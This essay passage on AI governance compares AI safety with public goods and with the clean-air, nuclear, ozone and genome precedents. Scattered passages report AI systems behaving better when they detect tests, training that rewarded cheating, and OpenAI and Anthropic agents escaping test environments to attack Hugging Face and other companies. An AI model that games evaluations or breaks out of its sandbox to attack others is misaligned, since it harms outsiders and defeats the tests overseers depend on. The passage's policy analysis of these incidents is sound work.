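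Computing power meets neither condition for a public good. While one laboratory trains a model on a set of chips, no other laboratory can use them, and the owner of the chips can turn customers away. Governments can also exclude people, and Blomquist and colleagues cite the Biden administration's moves in January 2025 to restrict transfers of AI technology abroad. An hour of computing is therefore a private good, like Kaul's piece of cake. Blomquist and colleagues say the same of research money and specialist staff. Other parts of the infrastructure are closer to public goods. A million people can take a free online course in machine learning without using it up. But a student who finishes the course and cannot get computing time has received only the public part of the infrastructure.

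A published method for evaluating AI is both non-rival and non-excludable. Suppose a laboratory publishes a procedure for testing whether a model would help someone write malicious software. Any number of other laboratories can follow the procedure without using it up, and the first laboratory cannot take it back. If the laboratory keeps the procedure as a trade secret instead, it is still non-rival but excludable, which makes it a club good. Blomquist and colleagues expect such secrets to leak eventually, because AI researchers have usually made their papers and much of their code public. That may be less true of work that also makes systems more capable, since companies and states have a reason to keep it to themselves.

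The exact questions in a test are harder to classify than the procedure. If a developer trains its model on published questions, the model's score becomes a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. Each developer that does this makes the test a little less useful to everyone who relies on the results. Published questions can therefore become a common good, like ocean fish, and an evaluator may have to keep its questions secret.

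Shared scientific understanding and the common stock of safety knowledge are closely related. The first is knowledge of what AI can do and what its dangers are, and the second is knowledge of how to prevent harm. One example is the finding that some models can detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. Any team can use this finding without leaving less of it for others, and once it is published nobody can be kept from it. But applying it takes people who can design a test the model will not recognise, and they work in only a few places.

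Some parts of governance capability are likewise easier to share than others. A well-designed form for reporting AI accidents costs almost nothing to copy, but the official who reads the reports can handle only so many a day, and a government that lends her to a neighbour has to do without her. Blomquist and colleagues accept that the expertise needed to apply good practice may be rival and, for a time, excludable.

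Whether a beneficial AI system is a public good depends on how it is released. A company that sells subscriptions to a model can refuse anyone it likes, so the model is a club good, and at busy hours its users also compete for the same chips. An *open-weight* model, whose files anyone can download and run, passes both tests about as well as anything in AI does. Its dangers pass them too, because a criminal can also download the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. The tests concern only who can use something, not whether it does good or harm.

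Safe and controllable systems are the candidate closest to clean air, although safety here covers two kinds of protection. One kind also protects outsiders, as a car's brakes protect pedestrians as well as the driver. If OpenAI's models had stayed inside their exercise in July 2026, Hugging Face would have been spared an attack without paying for any of OpenAI's precautions, and nobody could have excluded it from that benefit. The other kind protects only the customer, as seat belts protect only the people inside the car. For example, a company can charge more for an AI system that gives its customers more accurate medical answers than a cheaper rival. Customers will pay for this kind of safety, but markets neglect the kind that also protects outsiders.

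Human agency, meaning that people keep meaningful choice and control over their own lives, is also only partly excludable. A country can give its workers the right to have a person review any dismissal that an algorithm recommends, while workers in a neighbouring country have no such right. This kind of agency is excludable by nationality, as most rights are. But if an AI system escaped everybody's control and became powerful enough to shape events around the world, people everywhere would lose some say over their future, and no country could opt out.

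### The case for layers

Blomquist and colleagues conclude that people should think of AI's counterpart to clean air as several connected layers rather than a single good. The technical layer consists of safe, reliable systems and the tests and protocols that make them so. The knowledge layer is what people understand about AI and how to govern it. The institutional layer consists of organisations and procedures, such as plans for responding to incidents.

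Suppose a test, which belongs to the technical layer, finds that a new model can break into electricity companies' computers. Somebody still has to know how well the laboratory result predicts what the model would do elsewhere, and somebody needs the authority to delay the model's release. Without that authority, even a good test that is read correctly protects no one, and a regulator with full legal powers can do little better without a reliable test.

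The layers also fail in different ways. People have to create and maintain technical safety, whereas air exists without human effort. Knowledge can be free to everyone even when only a few institutions are able to apply it. Procedures spread easily between countries, but they often begin in one. American nuclear regulation improved after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and those improvements later fed into international standards. Blomquist and colleagues think international AI rules might likewise be built from national ones.

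This is a convincing account of what has to be supplied, but it doesn't show that there is no single good. Clean air also has layers, including filters and cleaner fuels, knowledge of which pollutants do harm, and agencies that inspect factories, yet people still regard it as one good. Blomquist and colleagues partly accept this point, allowing that knowledge and governance may be tools for producing safety rather than goods in their own right. That is true of most of what they place in the layers.

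A better reason to doubt that AI has one simple equivalent is that people have not agreed on the condition they want. An inspector can measure the soot in a cubic metre of air, and less is better. Blomquist and colleagues use "AI safety" to cover concerns ranging from biased decisions and privacy violations to threats to the stability of society. No instrument measures these on one scale, and a developer could improve on one while getting worse on another.

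### One simple good, and whether it could be human agency

Giving up on a single good makes political campaigning harder. People who campaigned against smoke could ask for clean air, and the public understood what they wanted and why. A popular campaign for interconnected layers of governance is hard to imagine. If campaigns depend on a good that people can name, a list of seven goods may achieve less than a rough slogan, even if the list is more accurate.

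It is uncertain how much campaigns depend on this. Blomquist and colleagues list it as an open question how far talk of global public goods has driven collective action. The two positions are also compatible, because a campaign can demand one thing and the laws that follow can be as complicated as they need to be. The practical question is whether any of the seven would serve as the demand.

Human agency looks like the strongest proposed good. It comes first among the framings that Blomquist and colleagues consider promising. Unlike a testing protocol, it is something people want for its own sake, and a campaigner can express it in a few words, such as "humans stay in charge".

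There is some evidence that those words are popular. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports a poll in which American voters chose between two visions of AI development. In the first, AI serves people rather than replacing them, and humans stay in charge. In the second, AI progresses quickly, governments avoid "heavy rules", and markets decide what works. Voters preferred the first by 80% to 10%. But this is a campaign's own poll, and its first statement also promised protection for children, strong privacy rights, limits on the concentration of power and penalties for companies that cause harm, so a voter who cared only about children would have picked it. The result suggests that a package containing human control is very popular in the United States, but it doesn't show whether human control would be popular by itself.

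Agency also has weaknesses that clean air lacks. More of it is not always better, since people willingly give up some control to save time or effort, as when they let software choose their route or hand over a tax return. It is also harder to rely on governments to provide it. One of the listed harms is automated oppression, and a state that uses AI to watch its citizens is unlikely to campaign against that.

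A demand for human agency covers loss of control well, but its most serious gap is deliberate misuse, which also worried the Venice scientists. If a terrorist uses AI to make a dangerous virus, a human is in charge throughout, and the people who die have not lost control over AI in any ordinary sense.

Campaigners could avoid some of these problems by demanding only that people always be able to stop or correct any AI system powerful enough to harm everyone. This good is non-rival and non-excludable, it still lets people delegate tasks such as tax returns to AI, and testers can at least try to find out whether a given system meets the demand. The demand is also close to the red lines from Beijing on systems that copy themselves or deceive their creators. Campaigners would still need a second demand to address the terrorist whose system obeys him perfectly, and there may be no simpler way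 to cover both dangers.

### What has been supplied since

Of the proposed goods, knowledge has been supplied the most so far. In May 2026 Singapore brought scientists together to update a list of research priorities that a first meeting had drawn up in 2025. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities appeared in July with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They could agree because, in their view, research on managing AI's risks usually does little to weaken a company's or country's competitive position, at least if it avoids sensitive intellectual property. The Venice scientists had asked states to separate safety from competition in the same way.

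The document passes both tests, since anyone can read it. But it is a list of needed research, most of which has yet to be done. Its contributors also observed that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents if developers had used them. Those developers lacked a reason to apply existing knowledge, and publishing more of it would not have given them one.

There may also be too many documents of this kind. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Beforehand, a co-leader of its session on safe and trustworthy AI complained in Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that three efforts had largely proceeded in isolation: the Singapore Consensus, a British-funded report on the state of AI safety, and a forthcoming report from the global South. The co-leader compared this to regulating road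 safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or a definition of a car. Some duplication is useful because separate groups can catch each other's mistakes. But a shared definition is a coordination good, so having three definitions is less useful than having one.

After two international summits, several governments also set up AI safety institutes to test models and develop standards, and the United States promoted a network to connect them. According to *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), a preview from Tsinghua University's CISS, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was to hold its first meeting in the United States in November 2024, with risk assessment and safety testing of frontier models on the agenda. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reported that the United States was working with other countries on joint tests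 of these models. Some of the institutes now have "security" in their names, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, leading Chinese institutions launched a separate body, the China AI Safety & Development Association, at the Paris summit in February 2025 and presented it as the country's counterpart to a safety institute. People from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and from Chinese research bodies still contributed to the Singapore Consensus, so scientists on both sides at least meet.

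The network's output is partly a club good, since its members can keep the results of a joint test to themselves. A country outside the network still benefits if those results lead a developer to fix a dangerous model, but it cannot check whether this is happening.

Governments have shown at least as much interest in spreading AI as in protection from it. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, said that AI should become an international public good, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's Shanghai conference. Jiang (2026), of Fudan University, argued in *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径* for open-source software and wider sharing of technology, so that AI would be a public resource rather than a tool of competition among a few countries. Jiang also wanted safety to have equal weight with development. Participants at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 endorsed two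 voluntary schemes, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. The Global AI Impact Commons would help countries copy one another's uses of AI. The Trusted AI Commons, a small version of the common stock of safety knowledge, would collect technical resources and good practice on security.

These aims can conflict. The scientists in Singapore estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. Sharing such models widely makes AI more of a public good, but it also gives anyone with enough computing power access to last year's most dangerous abilities.

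That is one reason why the Singapore group gave *resilience* a separate section in 2026. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm from AI when prevention fails. Examples are repairing software faster than attackers can exploit it, and screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the ingredients of a pathogen. Resilience was not among the seven candidates, but parts of it pass the tests easily. A repair to widely used free software protects everyone who installs it, whereas a hospital's backup generator protects only that hospital. A country can also build much of its resilience without waiting for the United States, China or any company to agree, which is an advantage over restraint by developers.

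Another addition is an information environment that people can trust. In January 2026, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed six results for the UN talks, including a declaration on AI and information integrity and a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. Trust in what one sees and hears is non-rival, since one viewer's confidence that a video is genuine doesn't reduce another's. Each convincing forgery makes genuine recordings a little less believable, including recordings of people the forger has never heard of, and almost none of that harm falls on the forger. Trustworthy information resembles clean air more than frontier safety does, because the damage comes from very many small sources and builds up gradually. But it is less global than the atmosphere. A fake speech in Hungarian does most of its harm in Hungary,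 and the government there could act against it without a treaty.

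## When a comparison with the past supports a policy

When Robinson and Üzümcü argue that the world has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI, they are arguing from analogy. Such arguments usually leave out some of their steps. With the steps filled in, an argument for borrowing a policy runs as follows:

1. An earlier problem had certain features.
2. A policy worked against that problem because of those features.
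3. AI has the same features.
4. So the policy should work for AI.

Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion is only probable, because AI may have some other feature that would make the policy fail. But most of these arguments go wrong in the premise that the policy worked *because of* the features in question.

### Which similarities count

In a 1966 book, the philosopher Mary Hesse wrote analogies out as a table with a column for each of the two things compared. She called similarities between the columns *horizontal* relations and connections within a column *vertical* relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* illustrates her method with an argument Thomas Reid made in 1785. Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons, so they might have inhabitants too. His argument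 has many horizontal relations but no vertical one, because it gives no reason to think that a planet's moon or rotation has anything to do with whether it supports life.

Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal. She also ruled out any analogy in which the new case is known to lack something essential to the result in the old one. According to *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, the philosopher Paul Bartha thought her account still put too much weight on horizontal relations, and he built his own "articulation model" around vertical ones. In his model, anyone who argues from analogy must first explain how the features and the result are connected in the old case, then check that nothing in the new case would break the connection.

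Courts reason this way. In 1932 the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill because of a dead snail in her bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could foresee that carelessness would do harm, and she had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court applied the same principle to engineers whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defect. A lift is far more like a crane than it is like a bottle of ginger beer, but liability depended on whether the victim could have checked for the defect.

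Many arguments about AI don't identify the features that made the earlier policy workable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and people have often proposed a similar agency for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. These works usually justify the comparison by pointing out that both technologies could transform the world, have peaceful and harmful uses, came out of scientific breakthroughs and matter strategically. These similarities may be real, but they don't explain what makes inspection possible. Inspectors can do their job because uranium and plutonium are physical substances that they can measure and account for. AI software is much harder to monitor, so the case for inspecting it looks weak. The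 case looks somewhat better for the specialised chips that AI developers need, which is why several of the works propose tracking chips instead.

It is also hard to show that a past policy worked. Hatz notes that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, and that there has been only one nuclear age to learn from. We therefore cannot compare it with a nuclear age that had no inspectors.

Critics of an analogy, like its supporters, can overlook that a difference may matter for one policy and not for another. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is fundamentally different from nuclear technology because it is a general-purpose technology. This is a serious objection to banning AI, since a ban would also prevent many beneficial uses. It is a much weaker objection to requiring developers to report accidents, because electricity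 is also a general-purpose technology and its suppliers can report accidents.

### Other uses of an analogy

In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and their policy implications. They include a brain, a weapon, a new kind of electricity, a pollutant and a "global priority for shared good". He warns that choosing one hides the others, which would favour different rules. For example, people who call data "the new oil" treat it as the property of whoever extracts it, while people who compare it to sunlight want everyone to share it.

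Not every analogy is meant to justify a policy, and a weaker conclusion requires less proof. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder points out that governments do not let private companies build, own or sell nuclear weapons, and concludes that governments should control AI like nuclear technology. This argument transfers a policy from one case to another, so it needs all three premises, including an account of why state ownership of weapons has worked.

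An analogy can also make people willing to discuss more options. Between 1944 and 1951, scientists and officials seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation. Their proposals failed, but Hatz found that they still make it easier to discuss something equally ambitious for AI. The precedent shows that serious people can consider such an idea, though not that the idea is good, and its failure is some evidence that it would be hard to carry out.

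Other comparisons convey how much is at stake. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* recalls J. Robert Oppenheimer's description of the United States and the Soviet Union as two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. For this purpose, the dangers need only be similar in size and in how they trap the rivals. Readers who accept the comparison have a reason to take AI seriously, but they need further argument to choose between institutions.

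Finally, people can learn from the differences between two cases. Hatz considers this one of the main values of the nuclear comparison, since it can show why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. For instance, publishing the files of a trained model has no nuclear equivalent. People who download a finished model don't need the chips it took to train it, so controlling chips can't be the whole of an AI policy.

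People easily move from comparing the stakes of two problems to proposing the same policy for both. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 compared only the stakes of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war. By June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had proposed an AI version of the IAEA, and *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) objected to the idea. Someone can accept that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war and still agree with Afina and Lewis that the nuclear model would suit AI badly.

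### Six questions to ask about a precedent

The success of a policy against a shared danger usually depends on a few features of the danger and of the people who cause it. Six questions cover most of these features.

1. *Who causes the harm, and who bears it?* People who harm mainly themselves have a reason to stop without being told, but people whose harm is an externality have much less of one.
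2. *Does restraint cost an advantage over rivals?* A subsidy can cover the price of a factory's filter, but it cannot make up for disarming while an enemy does not.
3. *Can outsiders measure compliance?* If they cannot, those who keep an agreement will suspect the others of cheating, and may start cheating themselves.
4. *Is there a substitute for the harmful activity?* It is much easier to give something up when another product does the same job at a similar price.
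5. *How many failures are enough for disaster?* If damage adds up gradually, a policy can succeed although some people ignore it, but if one failure is enough, the problem is close to a weakest link.
6. *Can damage be undone in time to learn from it?* Engineers made boilers and aircraft safer largely by studying accidents. This works only if people survive the accident and can change the rules before the next one.

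It makes little sense to compare clean air, disease control or peace between states with AI in general, because AI poses different kinds of danger. A court can put right the harm done by a program that unfairly rejects job applicants, and one such program is not a disaster. If a system escapes its developers' control, the harm may be impossible to put right, and a single case may be a disaster.

### The Human Genome Project as a model

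The questions also apply to precedents that had nothing to do with preventing a disaster. *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* (Coral, 2024) proposes modelling AI governance on the Human Genome Project. Lilian Coral, who heads the Open Technology Institute at the American think tank New America, wants universities, national laboratories and companies around the world to work together to spread AI's benefits, instead of "hoarding access" to it and thinking only about risk. Real World Data Science's *An AI for humanity* (2023) made a similar proposal. It argued that without public funding, one or two technology companies might get most of the benefits, much as the private company Celera might have gained control over the human genome.

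The Human Genome Project, which officially began in October 1990 and took 13 years, set out to map and sequence human DNA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Human Genome Project*, it brought to biology a "big science" model previously confined to physics. Under two of its rules, which Coral highlights, laboratories released their data within 24 hours and 5% of the budget went to studying the project's ethical, legal and social implications.

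The project produced the sequence, but its other results are harder to judge. In an interview with Tech Brew (2025), a researcher named Donnelly admitted that "we've overstated the impact" on people's health for many years, though he expected a big impact in the next five or ten years. The ethics programme still exists, and Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, credit it with helping a global field of research to grow. This shows that a fixed share of a budget can produce a lot of research on ethics, but not how much harm that research has prevented.

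The scientific part succeeded because everyone agreed on what the finished product would be and laboratories could divide the work. Each stretch of DNA that one laboratory published helped the others and endangered hardly anyone. Public funders also paid for much of the work, so they could insist on publication. The table compares the project with the danger of an accident or misuse involving frontier AI.

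| | Human Genome Project | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who causes and who bears the harm** | Little harm from the work itself; employers or insurers might misuse genetic data | Developers or criminals cause it; outsiders bear most of it |
| **Cost of restraint against rivals** | Publishing early gave up a head start, but public funders covered the costs | Waiting may mean losing customers and a technical lead |
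| **Whether outsiders can measure compliance** | Yes, by looking for the data | Yes for publication, but only poorly for safety |
| **Substitute** | None needed | Weaker or narrower systems, for some tasks |
| **Failures needed for disaster** | No number; a late laboratory caused a delay | Possibly one |
| **Whether damage can be undone** | Later versions could correct errors | Not once copies of a dangerous model have spread |

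The two columns differ in almost every row because the project aimed to produce something, whereas much of AI safety aims to prevent something. The project is therefore a good precedent for pooling the kinds of safety research that the Singapore Consensus lists, but a poor one for publishing frontier models.

In computer security, publishing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders can then repair it. Maas points out that this may not hold for AI research, since the weaknesses an AI system exploits may lie in society, where repairs are slow, expensive or impossible. Openness was safe for the genome because it gave attackers hardly anything to use. The comparison with computer security suggests that openness about AI will be safe only where defenders can use what is published faster than attackers can.

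Coral also argues that the nuclear comparison does harm because it has led people to treat AI as a weapon to be hoarded and contained. AI Frontiers objects that the comparison raises false hopes of stopping AI models from spreading. But not everyone who compares AI with nuclear weapons wants containment. In 2024, a commission that reports to the US Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, as War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* recounts. In this case, the comparison may well do harm by encouraging a race.

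It is uncertain how much difference such comparisons make. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which some people read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Most people in both groups preferred law enforcement, but the "virus" group leaned more towards measures like those used in public health. If comparisons with nuclear weapons have an effect of that size, dropping the comparisons would not make companies open up their models, because companies also have commercial reasons to keep their models closed.

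Governments can draw on more than one precedent. RAND found that no past system for governing technology is a perfect match for AI, but that each offers lessons. A government could fund a shared safety research project like the genome project and also restrict the release of dangerous AI models.

### If new risks resemble old ones

Some people doubt that AI needs any of these large precedents. Two writers argue this in an essay for Breakthrough Journal, written after the Hugging Face attack. They claim no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent their careers separating what they regard as real environmental risks from exaggerated ones. They have concluded from that work that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the remedies are more readily available and less sweeping.

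Their account of the Hugging Face attack is a good example. The agents used methods that human hackers have used for decades. Training had rewarded cheating that nobody noticed. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and huge computing budgets in a badly secured environment, and deliberately switched off some of its standard safeguards. These causes suggest ordinary remedies, such as securing the test environment and catching cheating during training. They also stress that every prominent incident has involved models undergoing training or tests, which they compare to test flights that push an aircraft to its limits so engineers can find where it fails.

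The comparison with test flights is less reassuring than intended. Test pilots fly away from populated areas, but Hugging Face was harmed without having agreed to take part in a test. Daalder describes three further cases in which Anthropic's models got out of a test environment and attacked the systems of companies that had nothing to do with the tests.

The general rule that new risks resemble old ones is itself an argument from analogy, from environmental alarms to alarms about AI, so sceptics who rely on it also need to explain why the earlier fears proved exaggerated. One likely reason is that the damage built up over decades, which gave people time to find substitutes, pass laws and correct their mistakes. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, observes that past technological upheavals eventually became governable, but adds that AI spreads faster than nuclear technology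 did and that treaties may be too slow for it. The rule should hold quite well where harm from AI builds up slowly, as with biased decisions, but it is much less reassuring about harm that could become irreversible before anyone has learned from it.

Still, the sceptics are right to look first at the closest precedent. If a criminal uses AI to break into a hospital's computers, that precedent is the law and practice of computer security, which needs stronger enforcement more than it needs a treaty modelled on arms control. If the criminal uses AI to make a virus, the closest precedent is the control of dangerous pathogens. Anyone who proposes to borrow a whole international regime should therefore have to show what these smaller measures would miss. This is easiest to show for irreversible dangers that one developer can impose on everybody, and hardest for dangers that a company could have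 avoided by leaving its safeguards on.

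## Clean air: cutting a harm that producers pass on to others

Air pollution is the textbook example of an externality, and rich countries have greatly reduced it since the 1950s. They did so mainly through bans, standards and prices that made producers bear costs that used to fall on other people. An AI developer is in a similar position to a polluter, since it earns the revenue from a system while outsiders bear much of the risk.

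Clean air, the ozone layer and the climate are three separate problems, though writers on AI often treat them as one precedent. Blomquist and colleagues, for example, list clean air under climate. Dirty air harms the people who breathe it, through particles and gases that come mostly from burning fuel. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, blocks ultraviolet light, and chemicals from refrigerators and spray cans thinned it without making the air any worse to breathe. Carbon dioxide warms the planet but does not harm the lungs at outdoor concentrations. Ozone is also a pollutant near the ground. Al-Monitor's *One third of world population exposed to harmful air pollution* (2026) reports that heatwaves, wildfires and emissions exposed a third of humanity to extremely high levels of it in the first eight months of 2026. Efforts against the three problems have had very different results, so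 each needs its own comparison with AI.

### Smoke and sulphur

In December 1952, five days of cold, still weather trapped coal smoke over London. At least 4,000 people died, and later estimates run as high as 12,000. Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956. It let local councils ban chimney smoke in areas they chose, and public money covered most of the cost of replacing a household's coal grate. Households could still heat their homes with coke, gas or electricity. Another severe smog in December 1962 killed several hundred Londoners, far fewer than in 1952.

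Britain relied on tall chimneys for its power stations. These cleared the air in nearby towns, but the wind carried the sulphur dioxide across the North Sea, where it fell as acid rain on Norwegian and Swedish lakes. In 1979 more than thirty European and North American states signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. It set no limits on emissions, but its members shared a network of monitoring stations and a model of how winds carry pollution, so governments could see how much of each country's sulphur landed in each of the others. Limits came in 1985, when 21 countries promised to cut sulphur emissions to 30% below their 1980 level by 1993. Britain did not sign, but the countries that did together cut their emissions by more than half. The treaty did not cause all of that reduction, because France, for one, was already replacing coal and oil with nuclear power.

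The American Clean Air Act of 1970 required the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for common pollutants on health grounds. It also required carmakers to cut the main emissions of new cars by about 90% within a few years, although no one was yet mass-producing a device that could do this. Carmakers missed the original deadline, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. According to the EPA, emissions of six common pollutants fell by 78% between 1970 and 2020, while the economy more than tripled.

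In 1990 Congress capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations and let the stations trade permits. Each station received one permit for every ton it was allowed to emit, and could sell any it did not need. Suppose two stations must each cut 1,000 tons, and a ton costs $200 to remove at the first and $600 at the second. Without trade, they spend $800,000 in total. With trade, the first can cut 2,000 tons for $400,000 and sell 1,000 permits to the second at $400 each. Each station saves $200,000, and total emissions are the same as without trade.

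Such a market needs a way to measure emissions. Monitors in the chimneys did this continuously, and a station that exceeded its permits paid $2,000 for each extra ton. Many stations could comply cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, which lower rail charges had made affordable. Power-station emissions fell from about 15.7 million tons in 1990 to less than 1 million in 2020, although later rules and cheap natural gas account for much of the fall.

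### Deaths today, and the American retreat

The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air 2025* (2025), a regular international assessment, attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution. Nine in ten were in low- and middle-income countries, with more than 2 million each in India and China. Fine particles outdoors caused 4.9 million of the deaths and smoke inside homes caused 2.8 million, according to NDTV, which adds that only high blood pressure causes more early deaths. ETV Bharat's *వాయు కాలుష్యంతో 84 లక్షల అకాల మరణాలు* (2026) reports a newer UN estimate of 8.4 million deaths a year, though the difference may come from method rather than from worse air. Euronews' *Countries failing air quality targets could save 9 million lives* (2026) reports that meeting air quality targets could save 9 million lives a year.

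Poorer countries have made progress too. Cleaner household energy has cut deaths from indoor smoke by more than 36% since 2000, particularly in China and South Asia, according to MyJoyOnline, though 11% of the world's people live in countries with no national air standards. Funding is scarce, with lenders committing $4.7 billion to the problem in 2024, according to Anderson (2026) in *Less Than 1% Of International Development Finance Targets Air Pollution*.

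The United States is trying to undo some of its own clean air rules. In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles, or soot, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Under President Trump the agency asked a court to strike down that limit, arguing partly that its previous leadership had not considered the cost to business. Three appeal judges unanimously refused in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). Industry groups and 25 states then asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Lotshaw, 2026, *Industries, States Take Soot Rule Fight To Supreme Court*). Shapiro and Burrus support the challengers in *Amicus Brief*, arguing that the EPA skipped the thorough review the law requires and that many places cannot comply because wildfires produce 44% of the particles nationwide.

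The State Department has also ended air monitoring at American embassies. This has worsened the shortage of data in regions with few monitors of their own, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate-Fueled Wildfires and Dust Storms Drove Up Air Pollution Around the World*.

Still, the soot limit has so far survived a change of president, because Congress wrote the duty to set such limits into law. Congress had not done the same for AI when a 2023 executive order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) notes that this requirement disappeared when President Trump rescinded the order.

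### The ozone treaty

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments turned this into a full phase-out.

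Two features of the treaty helped to bring in reluctant countries. One was support for poorer countries, which had an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid for their conversion to other chemicals. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create it.

The other was a ban on trade in CFCs between members and non-members. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) describe this as creating a tipping point. Suppose ten countries trade with one another, each trading partner is worth 1 unit to a country, and staying out of the treaty saves a country 3 units. If four of the other nine have joined, a country has four partners if it joins and five if it doesn't, so it stays out. If seven have joined, it has seven partners if it joins and two if it doesn't, so joining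 brings 5 more units of trade, which is more than the 3 it would save by staying out. Above the tipping point of six, even a country that cares nothing about ozone will want to join. The Montreal Protocol therefore took effect only once countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

Every country has now joined the treaty, and production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%. Scientists advising the treaty's members expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Air measurements can also reveal cheating. In 2018 scientists found that one CFC was declining more slowly than it should. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, where emissions soon fell.

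The ozone problem was also easier to solve than most. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could sell the replacements. The United States estimated that phasing out CFCs would prevent so many skin cancers that it would be worthwhile even if no other country did the same. Some of the replacements warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

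### Why carbon dioxide has been harder

Governments signed a climate convention in 1992 that followed much the same pattern as the ozone agreements. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

Cost explains part of the difference. CFCs were a minor input to a few products, whereas fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy and for a long time had no substitute at a comparable price. Where solar power and batteries have become cheap, countries now install them without a treaty requiring it, but steel, cement and aviation still lack a comparably cheap alternative.

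Each country's incentive to act is also weak. As in the earlier example of ten countries, a treaty holds together only if a single departure would end it, so it stays small. With the costs and benefits that Barrett and Dannenberg use, the treaty would have three members, whether the world had ten countries or two hundred.

A trade penalty might change this, as it did for ozone, but no climate treaty includes one. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a "climate club" whose members would tax carbon and put a tariff on imports from non-members. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt his assumption that non-members would not retaliate. In their experiment, groups voted on whether to link trade to a public good. Groups tried the link more often when a single player could impose it, but it also failed more often. They tried it less often but did better overall when it took effect only with enough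 votes to pass the tipping point.

American policy is moving in the opposite direction. In *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*, Goldberg (2026) writes that the EPA's repeal of greenhouse gas rules in September 2026 prepares the legal ground for abandoning climate regulation altogether, if the courts allow it.

### A known threshold and an uncertain one

Fear of a sudden disaster might make countries cooperate when gradual damage does not. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, using the experiment on which the Vienna researchers later modeled theirs. Here too, groups of ten students had 20 chips each, and every member lost €15 if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Ten of each student's chips cost 10 cents each to contribute and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents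 to each member of the group.

In some groups the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. If the other nine have given their share, the tenth can give 15 chips for €6 and avoid losing €15, so even a selfish student should pay. In other groups the students knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Once the total has passed 100, another chip cuts the risk of disaster by about one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the student who gives it. With the 5-cent payment, the student gets back 20 cents for a chip that costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the group, so the group would do best if everyone contributed everything, but a selfish student gives nothing.

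The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Their success rate fell from 80% when they knew the threshold to 7% when they did not, though the drop in Vienna was much smaller. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, found that cooperation depends sharply on how wide the range of possible thresholds is. If the range were only ten chips wide, giving would be in each student's own interest, because each €1 chip would return about €1.55 to the student who gave it.

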